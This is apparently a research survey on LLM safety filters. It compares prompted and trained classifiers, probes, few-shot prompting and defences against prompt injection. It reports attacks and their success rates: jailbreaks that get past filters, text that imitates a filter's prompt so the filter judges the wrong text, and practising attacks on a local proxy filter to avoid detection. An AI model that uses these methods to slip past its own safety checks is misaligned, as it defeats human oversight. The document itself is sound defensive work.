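Stopping early is useful only if the filter acts before the harmful details appear. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 responses to jailbreaks, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each response caught by the output filter at the point where the filter would have stopped it. Only 117 of these already contained harmful information, or 1.17% of all attempts. However, the model was somewhat less accurate as a filter that could check each token than when it gave its verdict as the next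 word, as a prompted filter does.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, a kind of filter that needs much less computation. It takes the numbers that the chat model has already computed while processing each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe almost matched a filter fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

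In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku filter. The system then combines their scores, which works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1%. A prompted filter that reads every message could hardly use so little compute, but a company could use one for the small share of traffic the probe passes on.

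### Learning from a newly discovered attack

A developer can quickly add a new attack to a filter's prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning the filter could work better with equally little information. They took six known jailbreak techniques and assumed the developer had seen only a few successful examples of each. For each technique, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations that applied it to other harmful requests.

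The researchers then updated Llama Guard 2, which they used as an input filter for three chat models. In the few-shot version, the filter's prompt included the five observed or imitated attacks most similar to each new request. In the fine-tuned version, the filter trained on the attacks, the imitations, and harmless requests. Three other methods neither put examples in the filter's prompt nor changed its weights.

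After one observed example of each technique, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants the filter had not seen, such as requests in a different code from the one in the examples. About one in 250 of the previously successful attacks still worked in the first case, and about one in 16 in the second.

The few-shot version improved too, and its performance dropped less on unseen variants than that of automatically written text-matching rules. But fine-tuning gave the lowest attack success rate for any given number of observed attacks, and it increased refusals of harmless requests the least. Generating more imitations made a large difference to the fine-tuned filter, which supports the argument that training can use more examples than a prompt can.

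This is good evidence about how to update a trained filter, but weaker evidence against prompting a general model. Both versions started from Llama Guard 2, which Meta had already fine-tuned for a fixed set of categories, and a general model might learn more from five examples. The fine-tuned filter's refusal rate may also be low partly because its harmless training requests came from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues also used to measure refusals. The variants were prepared in advance, so the experiment does not show what happens when an attacker adapts to the updated filter.

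### Do trained filters work on unfamiliar attacks?

The main objection to training is that a filter may learn the attacks in its training data and miss others. ShieldGemma did worse than its own prompted base model in *STACK*, which partly supports this worry. Young (2025) tested it directly in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, running ten trained filters on 1,300 texts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new texts presented a request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public texts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

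These accuracy figures are hard to compare, because about 500 of the public texts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A filter that rarely flags anything will score much better on the public texts even if it catches the same share of harmful texts in both sets. Young's overall results allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful texts each filter caught. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of the 10 harmless new texts each filter flagged.

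| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful texts caught, public | Harmful texts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful texts. Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful texts in both sets, so most of its apparent decline came from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless texts. Granite performed consistently but poorly, catching only about half of the harmful texts and wrongly flagging about a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases, it also answered the request instead of giving a verdict. Developers can avoid this by reading the score of the verdict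 token instead of letting the filter write freely.

Some of the new texts may also have been harder to label than the public ones. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want a chat model to answer. Young suggests that the filters may have seen some of the public texts in training, but acknowledges that the new texts may instead differ in kind. The test also does not show that prompting generalises better, because it included no prompted general models and did not calibrate the filters to a common false-positive rate.

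A supporter of training could reply that the remedy is more varied training data. In experiments at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that filters generally caught more held-out attacks at the same false-positive rate when trained on more examples, or on examples rewritten in more ways. Larger input filters also lost less performance on unfamiliar attacks. A filter for one narrow subject has an easier task than a general one, since it only needs to recognise new disguises for the same few topics.

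Even so, varied training data has not made filters secure against determined attackers. Specialists with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for a two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built before their final one. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that defeated deployed trained filters by observing only whether they blocked each text.

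### What large developers use

Anthropic still relies on trained filters for its most capable models. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic trained filters to distinguish four kinds of cybersecurity request: prohibited uses such as ransomware, risky professional work such as penetration testing, lower-risk work, and harmless tasks such as debugging. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, so a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer but does not always end in a refusal.

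A company can retrain such a filter quickly. Days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity filters, and on June 12, 2026, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The new filter also flagged more harmless coding requests. Without the false-positive rates before and after, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from recognizing the technique better and how much from blocking more requests of every kind.

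The second update had the opposite aim. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's constitution, generating new data and retraining the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to the weaker model and that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no attack success rates. In September, Anthropic said the filters on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at launch, but were still more likely to block a request than those on Opus 5.

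OpenAI's 2025 design also used filters in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast filter first checked whether a conversation concerned a high-risk subject such as biology, and only conversations that did went to a second filter that used more compute.

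## Whether examples in the prompt make a filter harder to fool

Adding labelled examples to the prompt could make a filter more accurate on ordinary texts, and could also help it catch texts written to get past it. Most studies measure only accuracy on ordinary texts, and a filter can improve on those without becoming harder to fool.

Accuracy can rise even when the filter is no better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Suppose that adding examples raises the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by 2 for every text. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks more texts of both kinds, and if it was missing many harmful ones, its accuracy improves. But the developer could have got the same result without examples by lowering the threshold to 0.12. When the thresholds are set to give both prompts the same false-positive rate, they block the same texts.

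Examples in the prompt could easily raise a filter's accuracy without making it more resistant to attack, because many models flag too much or too little, and the examples may only correct that bias. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models such as Flan-T5 labelled too few texts as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2's chat version labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

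### Accuracy on ordinary texts

In an early test in 2023, Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy, which differs from the policy Llama Guard learned in training. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect filter scores 1. Raising every text's score by the same amount leaves the area unchanged, so this measure avoids the problem described above.

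| Filter and prompt | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, zero-shot prompt with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard, few-shot prompt | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.856 |

Switching to OpenAI's categories added 0.010, and the few-shot prompt added another 0.025, enough to beat OpenAI's own tool on OpenAI's data. The few-shot prompt may have described the categories more fully than the zero-shot prompt did, so the examples may not account for the whole gain. Inan and colleagues report only one few-shot score, so we can't tell how much it depended on the examples they chose. They also tried a zero-shot prompt on a different dataset with Llama 2 that had not been trained as a filter, but it produced no usable answers. General models have improved so much since then that the size of these gains is weak evidence of what to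 expect from a current prompted filter.

A newer study, *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025), found larger gains with general models. Four models judged 3,000 YouTube videos, half of them harmful, from their titles. Few-shot prompts raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from 68.7% with no examples to 78.2% with eight, and six more examples made no difference (78.1%). Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that titles are so short that eight examples already cover everything relevant in them.

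For each title, software searched a labelled collection for examples that together covered as much of the title's content as possible. This probably helps, but it requires a labelled collection, and avoiding the work of labelling is one of the main reasons to prompt a filter instead of training it.

Bonagiri and colleagues also tried adding definitions of the harm categories to the prompt, which improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by at most 0.37%. In the Bluesky test, by contrast, detailed rules roughly halved the number of flagged posts. The difference may come from how the data was labelled. The Bluesky labels followed a written policy, so a model given the policy could reproduce them. The YouTube labels were a majority verdict of experts, crowdworkers and a language model, and examples may convey that kind of judgement better than definitions.

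### When examples make a model less accurate

Examples can also make a model much less accurate. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, Ovcharov (2026) had seven models classify 273 Ukrainian court decisions by type of case and by outcome. Adding three examples to the prompt lowered accuracy for four models on each task, though not the same four. The largest Qwen3 model's accuracy on outcomes fell from 93.8% to 67.8%. A model that always gave the most common outcome would have scored 84%.

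One possible cause was that the examples came from the rarer outcomes and made the model expect too many of them. Ovcharov tested this by giving Qwen3 five examples in roughly the natural proportions, but the model still scored only 67.4%. Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem either. Ovcharov blames the many word forms of Ukrainian, but this is a guess because the experiment had no second language for comparison. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Ovcharov gives Qwen3's few-shot accuracy as 67.8% in the main results and 49.1% in the test of different wordings, and doesn't explain the difference.

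Court decisions are much longer than most chatbot requests, and sorting them is not a safety task. The study is still a good reason to test a few-shot prompt against a zero-shot one before using it, especially in a language other than English. The same examples made three of the seven models slightly better at classifying outcomes and the other four worse, so results on one model don't reliably predict results on another.

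The order of the examples also matters, and the best order depends on the model. In the YouTube study, the two GPT models did better when the most similar example came last, next to the title they had to judge, while Mistral and Llama 2 did better when the examples stayed in the order the search selected them. Requiring equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples generally made GPT-4o-mini and Mistral less accurate than leaving the mix unrestricted.

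Position also matters when examples defend a chat model directly. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes using a single example of safe behaviour to defend Llama 3.1 8B against attacks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful behaviour. The safe example worked best at the very end, after the user's request. A filter has a different job, so its examples may work best elsewhere.

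### Resistance at a fixed false-positive rate

Unlike the classification studies above, *Rapid Response* tested texts that an attacker had disguised. Its few-shot version of Llama Guard 2 let fewer attacks through but also blocked more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues describe recalibrating the threshold only for their fine-tuned version, so some of the few-shot version's improvement may have come from blocking more texts of every kind.

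An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* avoids this problem. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet filter while keeping its false positives within fixed limits. They drew the examples from texts in their training data that the zero-shot filter had misclassified. They discarded texts of 1,000 tokens or more, chose at random from the rest, and alternated harmful and harmless examples in equal numbers.

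The filter generally caught more attacks as the number of examples grew. Because the false-positive limits stayed fixed, the improvement can't have come simply from blocking more requests of all kinds. Better instructions probably don't explain it either, because the zero-shot prompt already described the harm, warned that a request might be hidden in harmless text or a fictional story, and told the filter not to be overzealous. If the few-shot prompts kept these instructions, as seems likely, the examples were the only important difference.

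This is the best evidence that examples make a prompted filter harder to fool, but it covers only one model and one narrow subject. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so it did not measure how well the few-shot filter resists an attacker who adapts to it.

Choosing examples from the filter's own mistakes makes sense, since there is little point in showing it cases it already gets right. However, the method will also pick out wrongly labelled texts more often than a random choice would, because a filter that judges such a text correctly appears to have made a mistake. Language models generated most of Anthropic's training data, so it probably contained some wrongly labelled texts. Sharma and colleagues did not report a comparison with randomly chosen examples, which would have shown whether the method was worth using.

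Each example makes the prompt longer, which limits how many can be used. If all 32 examples in Anthropic's main comparison were close to the limit of 1,000 tokens each, they would take up about 32,000 tokens, more than the average conversation the filter checked. The length limit also excludes some of the most useful examples, such as attacks that hide a harmful request in pages of harmless text.

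### The two prompts in STACK

The few-shot prompt in *STACK* did very well on Gemma 2, but it differs from the zero-shot prompt in more than its examples. The table compares the output-filter versions of the two prompts.

| Element | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What to block | "Harmful or inappropriate content" | Dangerous information that would help a bad actor cause harm |
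| The user's stated purpose | Not mentioned | Ignore it, and treat the user as an insider threat |
| Examples | None | A disguised harmful response and a similar harmless one |
| Reasons for the labels | None | A short explanation with each example |
| Attempts to give the filter instructions | Not mentioned | Ignore them |
| Form of the answer | "Yes" or "no", then an explanation | The same |

Both prompts also put markers with a random code around the text to be judged.

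McKenzie and colleagues wrote a simple zero-shot prompt for the proxy filters to test whether an attack tuned on simple filters would work on more complex ones, not to compare the prompts. They used the few-shot prompt on Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and the zero-shot prompt only on Qwen3. They don't report how well the zero-shot filters resisted the three ready-made attacks, so there is no direct comparison even for Qwen3. They also didn't test whether removing any element of the few-shot prompt made the filter worse. The explanations that follow are therefore hypotheses.

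The definition of harm could matter a great deal. "Inappropriate" covers swearing, sexual jokes and rude remarks as well as weapons. If a filter gives merely rude texts high scores, they will use up much of its false-positive allowance, and the developer will have to raise the threshold, which lets more dangerous texts through. Asking whether the information would help someone cause harm should lower the scores of rude texts, so the developer could lower the threshold without blocking more harmless texts.

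The instruction to ignore the user's purpose could help against persuasive rephrasing. An attacker can keep trying new reasons until the filter's score is low enough, but only if the score depends on the reason given. The drawback is that a toxicologist's question, asked for a genuine purpose, may get the same score as a poisoner's.

The pair of examples in the input filter's prompt could be another way to teach the model to give less weight to a request's setting and more to the information the user wants. The harmful example asks which household materials could be used to hurt someone, and presents this as an academic exercise for forensic analysts. The harmless example asks about safety procedures for studying household substances in an academic forensic lab. Both requests have an academic setting and similar vocabulary, but different labels.

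Because of its academic setting, the harmful example also closely resembles one of the attacks in the experiment, persuasive rephrasing, which often uses academic justifications. The example could help the filter recognise that disguise without helping it much against others. Gemma 2 also stopped all the rewritten requests, but it might have done so without any examples.

The explanations attached to the labels could clarify what the examples are meant to show. Without them, a model might conclude that the harmful example is harmful because it mentions household chemicals. The explanation links the label to what a poisoner could learn. The explanations would be more useful if they were accurate. In the output filter's prompt, the explanation for the harmless example discusses the user's question, but the filter is supposed to judge the response and never sees the question.

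All of these hypotheses concern attacks written in ordinary language. A tuned string may consist of disconnected words with no stated reason or story, so examples of disguised requests are less useful for recognizing it. Against the full few-shot prompt, the best such attack tuned on the Gemma 2 system succeeded 71% of the time on ClearHarm. Without a matching result for the zero-shot prompt, we can't tell whether the examples made the attack any harder.

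### An experiment to separate the elements

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the prompt's elements on the same model, would show which elements matter. Young used a similar design to test five trained filters with each of seven styles of prompt. But each style changed many things at once, so that test could not isolate the effect of examples.

For the *STACK* prompts, the experiment needs six versions. Each of the two definitions of harm, the broad one and the one about helping a bad actor, would appear without examples, with labeled examples, and with labeled examples that include reasons. The reasons explain the labels, so they can't appear without examples. Everything else would stay the same, including the instruction to ignore the user's purpose. A later experiment could test that instruction in the same way.

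The researchers would then calibrate each prompt separately, perhaps to block 1% of harmless texts, and check the rate on texts they had not used for calibration. With 4,000 harmless texts, a 1% rate means about 40 blocked texts, so the measured rate would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Finally, they would run the same disguised harmful requests through all six filters.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented, and show the share of disguised harmful requests that get past each filter.

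| Definition of harm | No examples | Examples with labels | Examples with labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or inappropriate | 60% | 44% | 40% |
| Helps a bad actor | 36% | 32% | 30% |

The rate falls from 60% with the simplest prompt to 30% with the most complete one. The better definition alone removes 24 of those 30 points, adding labelled examples to it removes another 4, and adding reasons removes 2 more. Comparing only the simplest and most complete prompts could therefore lead someone to credit the examples with the whole drop.

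The examples remove 16 points with the broad definition but only 4 with the better one. This 12-point difference is called an *interaction*. Here it would mean that the examples and the better definition have overlapping effects, perhaps because both direct the filter to look for useful harmful information. A developer who already had the better definition would gain little from adding examples. If the examples removed 16 points with either definition, there would be no interaction, and they would be worth adding in both cases.

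Research on chat models gives a reason to expect that the effect of examples depends on the instruction they accompany. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added examples of refusals to two kinds of safety instruction. One told the model that it was a safe assistant, and the other told it that its task was to give safe responses. They tested five models with six ready-made kinds of jailbreak, which succeeded in 14% to 48% of attempts when the models had no safety instruction. For Qwen-7B-Chat, adding the examples to the first instruction raised the share of safe responses from 94.6% to 99.1%, but adding them to the second lowered it from 96.5% to 82.9%.

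Wang and colleagues conclude that examples help with the first kind of instruction and harm with the second, but the evidence for a benefit is weak. They report an average gain of 2.2 points with the first instruction and an average loss of 8.7 points with the second. The first average leaves out one of the five models, a reasoning model that did much worse with examples, while the second includes it. Adding that model to the first average turns the gain into a loss of 0.9 points. Across all four datasets, examples slightly reduced safety on average with either instruction. The results still show that the effect of examples can depend heavily on the instructions around them and on the model.

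A real experiment would also need many more harmful requests than the usual benchmarks contain. StrongREJECT has 313. With that number, the difference between 36% and 32% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 4-point effect could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 2,200 requests per prompt if the results were independent samples. Using the same requests for every prompt would reduce that number, because it removes the variation from some requests being easier to catch than others.

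A follow-up study should repeat the test with perhaps ten different pairs of examples, since one pair might happen to suit the attacks. It could also include a version with harmless filler of the same length as the examples, to show whether a longer prompt changes the results by itself.

The choice of harmful texts determines which of the two original questions the experiment answers. Plain harmful requests test accuracy on ordinary texts, while ready-made disguises test resistance to attackers who don't adapt. To measure resistance to attackers who do adapt, the researchers would have to tune a new attack on each of the six filters, with the same access and number of attempts for each. An attack tuned on one filter might fail on the others only because it was made for a different prompt, which would give those filters an unfair advantage.

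## Whether prompt layout keeps the judged text from steering the filter

A prompted filter receives its instructions, any examples and the text it has to judge as a single sequence of tokens. The developer writes the instructions and examples, but the judged text comes from the user or from the chat model answering the user. Nothing in the model's architecture separates instructions from the text to be judged. The model has to infer the difference from the tokens, so the judged text can influence how the filter interprets its task. Inan and colleagues warned of such prompt injection when they introduced Llama Guard, which also reads its instructions and the judged text in one prompt.

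### The usual protections

The simplest protection is a pair of delimiters, markers that show where the judged text begins and ends. A user who knows the markers can copy them, so some developers add a random identifier. McKenzie and colleagues used eight random hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so a user has almost no chance of guessing the right one. But the identifier helps only if it affects how the model reads the text. An ordinary program can reject a closing marker with the wrong identifier, while a language model processes it as more text.

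Chat models also accept messages in separate roles, so a developer can put the policy in a system message and the text to be judged in a user message. Companies train their models to give system messages priority, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to do this with examples of conflicting messages. But in the chatbot test described earlier, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard followed the user's message over the system message more often than the general models they came from did.

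Roles are a weak boundary partly because models seem to recognise them by style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a passage's role label from a model's internal activations. They put the same web texts under every label so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then analysed a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the model behind the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The labels made almost no difference in this test. On average, the classifier gave the model's written reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's.

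Developers can also add a warning to the prompt. The few-shot prompts in *STACK* tell the filter to ignore prompt injection attempts, in case the text gives it orders. They also state that there will be only one text to score, which is meant to address text that makes it unclear what the filter has to judge.

### Text that imitates the filter's prompt

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that text imitating a filter's own prompt structure could make each of five filters pass at least 93% of the harmful texts it had flagged. The attacker controlled only the judged text and saw no scores. The 93% comes from the most successful of 52 kinds of attack on each filter, chosen after the results were in. A kind of attack chosen before the main test got 72% to 100% of flagged texts past each filter.

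Kanwat ran the most detailed tests on Shieldstral, which takes its policy as a yes/no question. Across eight wordings of the policy, the attack's success rate ranged only from 87% to 100%, with a median of 99%, although Kanwat had expected it to depend heavily on the wording. A clearer policy can improve a filter's judgement, but that helps little if the filter judges the wrong text. Keeping the safety question secret did not protect the filter either, since an attacker who had to guess it still got every flagged request through.

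Putting the judged text in a separate message role did not reliably keep it from steering the filter. gpt-oss-safeguard had its policy in the system message and the text in the user message, and the attack chosen in advance still succeeded on 71.7% of the texts the filter had flagged. A separate role may still make attacks harder, since cruder imitations did much worse on this filter than on Shieldstral.

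Delimiters with a random identifier also did little to stop the attack. When Kanwat put them around the text in Shieldstral's prompt, the attack succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 100% without them. Altering characters that resembled the prompt's own labels left the success rate at 88%, and removing them left it at 91%. But Shieldstral's developers had not trained it to use such identifiers, and a large general model might make better use of them.

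Plain instructions to the filter seldom worked. They got at most 7.0% of flagged texts past four of the filters, but reached 20.2% on ShieldGemma. Adding a warning against such instructions to Shieldstral's policy did not change how often the imitation attack succeeded. The usual warning therefore targets the less effective attack, at least for these filters.

General models also resist plain instructions well. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five GPT and GLM models as prompted filters, with the policy in the system message and the text to be judged between tags. It also tested two kinds of trained filter and Jev, a commercial filter from TypeSafe AI. When the task was to moderate requests, direct instructions and attempts to justify the request reversed at most 6% of any system's blocks. Adding a sentence that asked only why someone might make such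 a request worked far better against some models. It reversed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks, compared with 9% of Jev's, although letting such a message through is not always a mistake.

Unlike the general models, Jev generates no text. The developer defines its questions in advance and sends the text separately, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. None of eight imitations of its input format got a blocked request through. But similar imitations got 19% to 29% of flagged phishing emails through. The researchers suggest that Jev resists better when it has a clear rule to check than when it has to weigh many small clues. It also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general models, so some of its resistance may come from blocking more.

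Kanwat's results warrant some caution. They come from a single independent researcher, and four of the five filters have 3 billion parameters or fewer. All five are trained filters, so the study does not measure how often the attack would fool a large general model with a carefully written prompt. On ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, part of the effect came from weaknesses unrelated to imitating the prompt.

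The filters also missed 10.7% to 72.0% of harmful texts when there was no attack. The attack success rates count only texts that a filter had flagged, which was 168 of 600 for ShieldGemma. Kanwat used a threshold of 0.5 instead of calibrating each filter, and a lower threshold would have stopped some attacks. In the first test on Shieldstral, lowering it to 0.1 reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 84%, but it would also have blocked more harmless texts.

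### Training the filter to judge the whole text

Kanwat's defence trains the filter to score a whole text at least as high as its most harmful part. A frozen copy of the original filter supplies the scores to learn from. If f₀(x) is the score that this copy gives to x, the target for a text c with parts s is

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over s of f₀(s) )

Suppose a manipulated text scores 0.02 as a whole, but its two parts score 0.97 and 0.01 when the copy scores them separately. The filter then learns to give the whole text 0.97. The first term, f₀(c), matters when a text is harmful only because of how its parts combine. Kanwat generated the manipulated training texts and so knew where each part began. After training, the filter reads a text in one pass without needing to divide it.

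Kanwat used the original text's score as the target to try to teach the filter to disregard whatever an attacker adds. Attacks then succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but the filter flagged just 0.8% of cases in which the original text was harmless and the addition was harmful. Filters trained with the maximum flagged more than 95% of those cases.

Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card. In two training runs, the success rate of attacks with structures and wording held out of training fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. The filter's ability to separate ordinary harmful and harmless texts barely changed, though the test was too small to rule out a modest loss. A simpler defence that blocked any text containing label-like patterns let 23.2% of the held-out attacks through. It also flagged 58.6% of harmless texts such as forms, FAQs and chat logs, while the trained filter flagged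 5.0%.

The experiment also helps explain why delimiters are weak. A filter has to learn what a boundary means before the boundary can help. Kanwat marked the text's boundaries with reserved tokens that a user cannot produce, which should work better than any random identifier. Without training, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time, slightly more than with no boundary. With training, it succeeded 0.9% of the time, about the same as with training alone.

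An adaptive search still succeeded on 47 of 50 texts. The attacker knew the defence and could see the filter's score after each of up to 300 attempts per text. Users of a company's chatbot normally can't see such scores. The search succeeded mostly with layouts that training had barely covered, so the low rates above apply only to attacks laid out like those in training. On 26 of the 47 texts, a search that did not imitate the prompt also succeeded, which suggests that layout is only part of the remaining problem. Adding the reserved tokens reduced the successes to 34 of 50, but this compares only one training run with the tokens and one without.

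### When equivalent prompts give different verdicts

A developer's choices of wording and order can also change a filter's verdicts, even on texts that no one has manipulated. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four small commercial models a safety policy and records of AI agents' actions. They rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators agreed kept its meaning. Models sometimes change their verdicts when they get the identical prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate of those changes from their results.

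Moving exceptions away from their rules and into a section at the front had the largest effect on most models, and changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond normal variation. The models responded sensibly to real changes in policy. A more lenient version changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one larger model in the study, showed no changes beyond normal variation when the policy's meaning stayed the same.

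*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found larger effects when it tested 12 prompts with the same definition of harm on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that Claude judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological weapons. There are no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate. The same prompts tended to be strict across several chat models' responses, so calibration might remove much of the difference, but this can't be checked because Claude gave verdicts without scores.

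The order of the rules can matter too. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, shuffled the policies given to several filters. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% for DynaGuard, a filter trained to read policies, and from 75.6% to 72.8% for Qwen3-4B, a general model. Qwen3-4B showed no drop when it reasoned before answering. The researchers also removed only the rule that a text had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it, but DynaGuard switched in only 36%.

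DynaGuard often seems to have relied on a general idea of harm instead of the rules it was given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found a similar tendency in 13 general and specialised models, which seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned. But lenient policies had a large effect in Weng and colleagues' test, so this resistance is far from universal.

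Wording also affects models' judgments outside safety. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 models on four evaluation tasks and found that rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four, after allowing for each model's normal variation. The loss was large enough to matter in practice on two of the tasks. Within one model family, size did not predict stability, so GPT-5.6 Sol's good result does not mean a developer can fix the problem by choosing a larger model.

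Rewording the material around the judged action has a smaller effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 filter set-ups that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They changed only the user's original request and kept the policy, the action and the correct label the same. For every general model, rewording the request in English changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than trivial spacing changes did. Translation had larger effects, especially on small and specialised filters. When the request was in Swahili, 12.1% of one specialised filter's verdicts changed, while those of the leading commercial models barely changed. Testing a small filter only in English could miss the effect of translation.

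None of these comparisons measures resistance to attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of attacks on language models used as judges, found that resistance varied substantially between prompt templates. The small differences between Kanwat's eight wordings are compatible with this finding, because those wordings changed the policy but kept the template around it the same.

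## The case that attacks carry over from a weaker filter

An attacker who tunes text directly on a company's filter has to send it a huge number of harmful requests. In the *STACK* attack on the Gemma 2 system, the published settings imply about 260,000 input-filter checks per tuning run, and McKenzie and colleagues made 20 runs. A company would probably notice. When the same researchers attacked Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's approval, they sent so many harmful requests that an ordinary user's account would have been banned. Automated tuning also failed on that system until they had a partly working attack, because an attacker can't tell which changes help when the filter blocks everything.

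If filters share weaknesses, an attacker can practise on a proxy filter on their own computer, where nobody monitors the attempts and the filter's score shows small improvements even in texts it would still block. The attacker then needs to contact the target filter only to use the finished attack. Keeping a filter's prompt and weights secret would then protect a company less than it might expect.

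### Do filters share weaknesses?

Prompted filters are built from general models trained on much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

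Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Moving a filter to a more accurate model may therefore make its mistakes more like those of other accurate models, including one an attacker might use as a proxy.

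Judges built in different ways can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities without generating text. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Errors here are disagreements with human raters, so some may reflect conventions that the raters followed but the judges weren't told about.

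These studies used ordinary inputs, and a shared mistake on an exam question is not necessarily a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closer to the question. They gave 20 open chat models 10,329 disguised harmful requests, made by applying 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 requests. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, which are called its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is

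J = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one)

When two models were highly similar, an attack's success on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so low similarity did not guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

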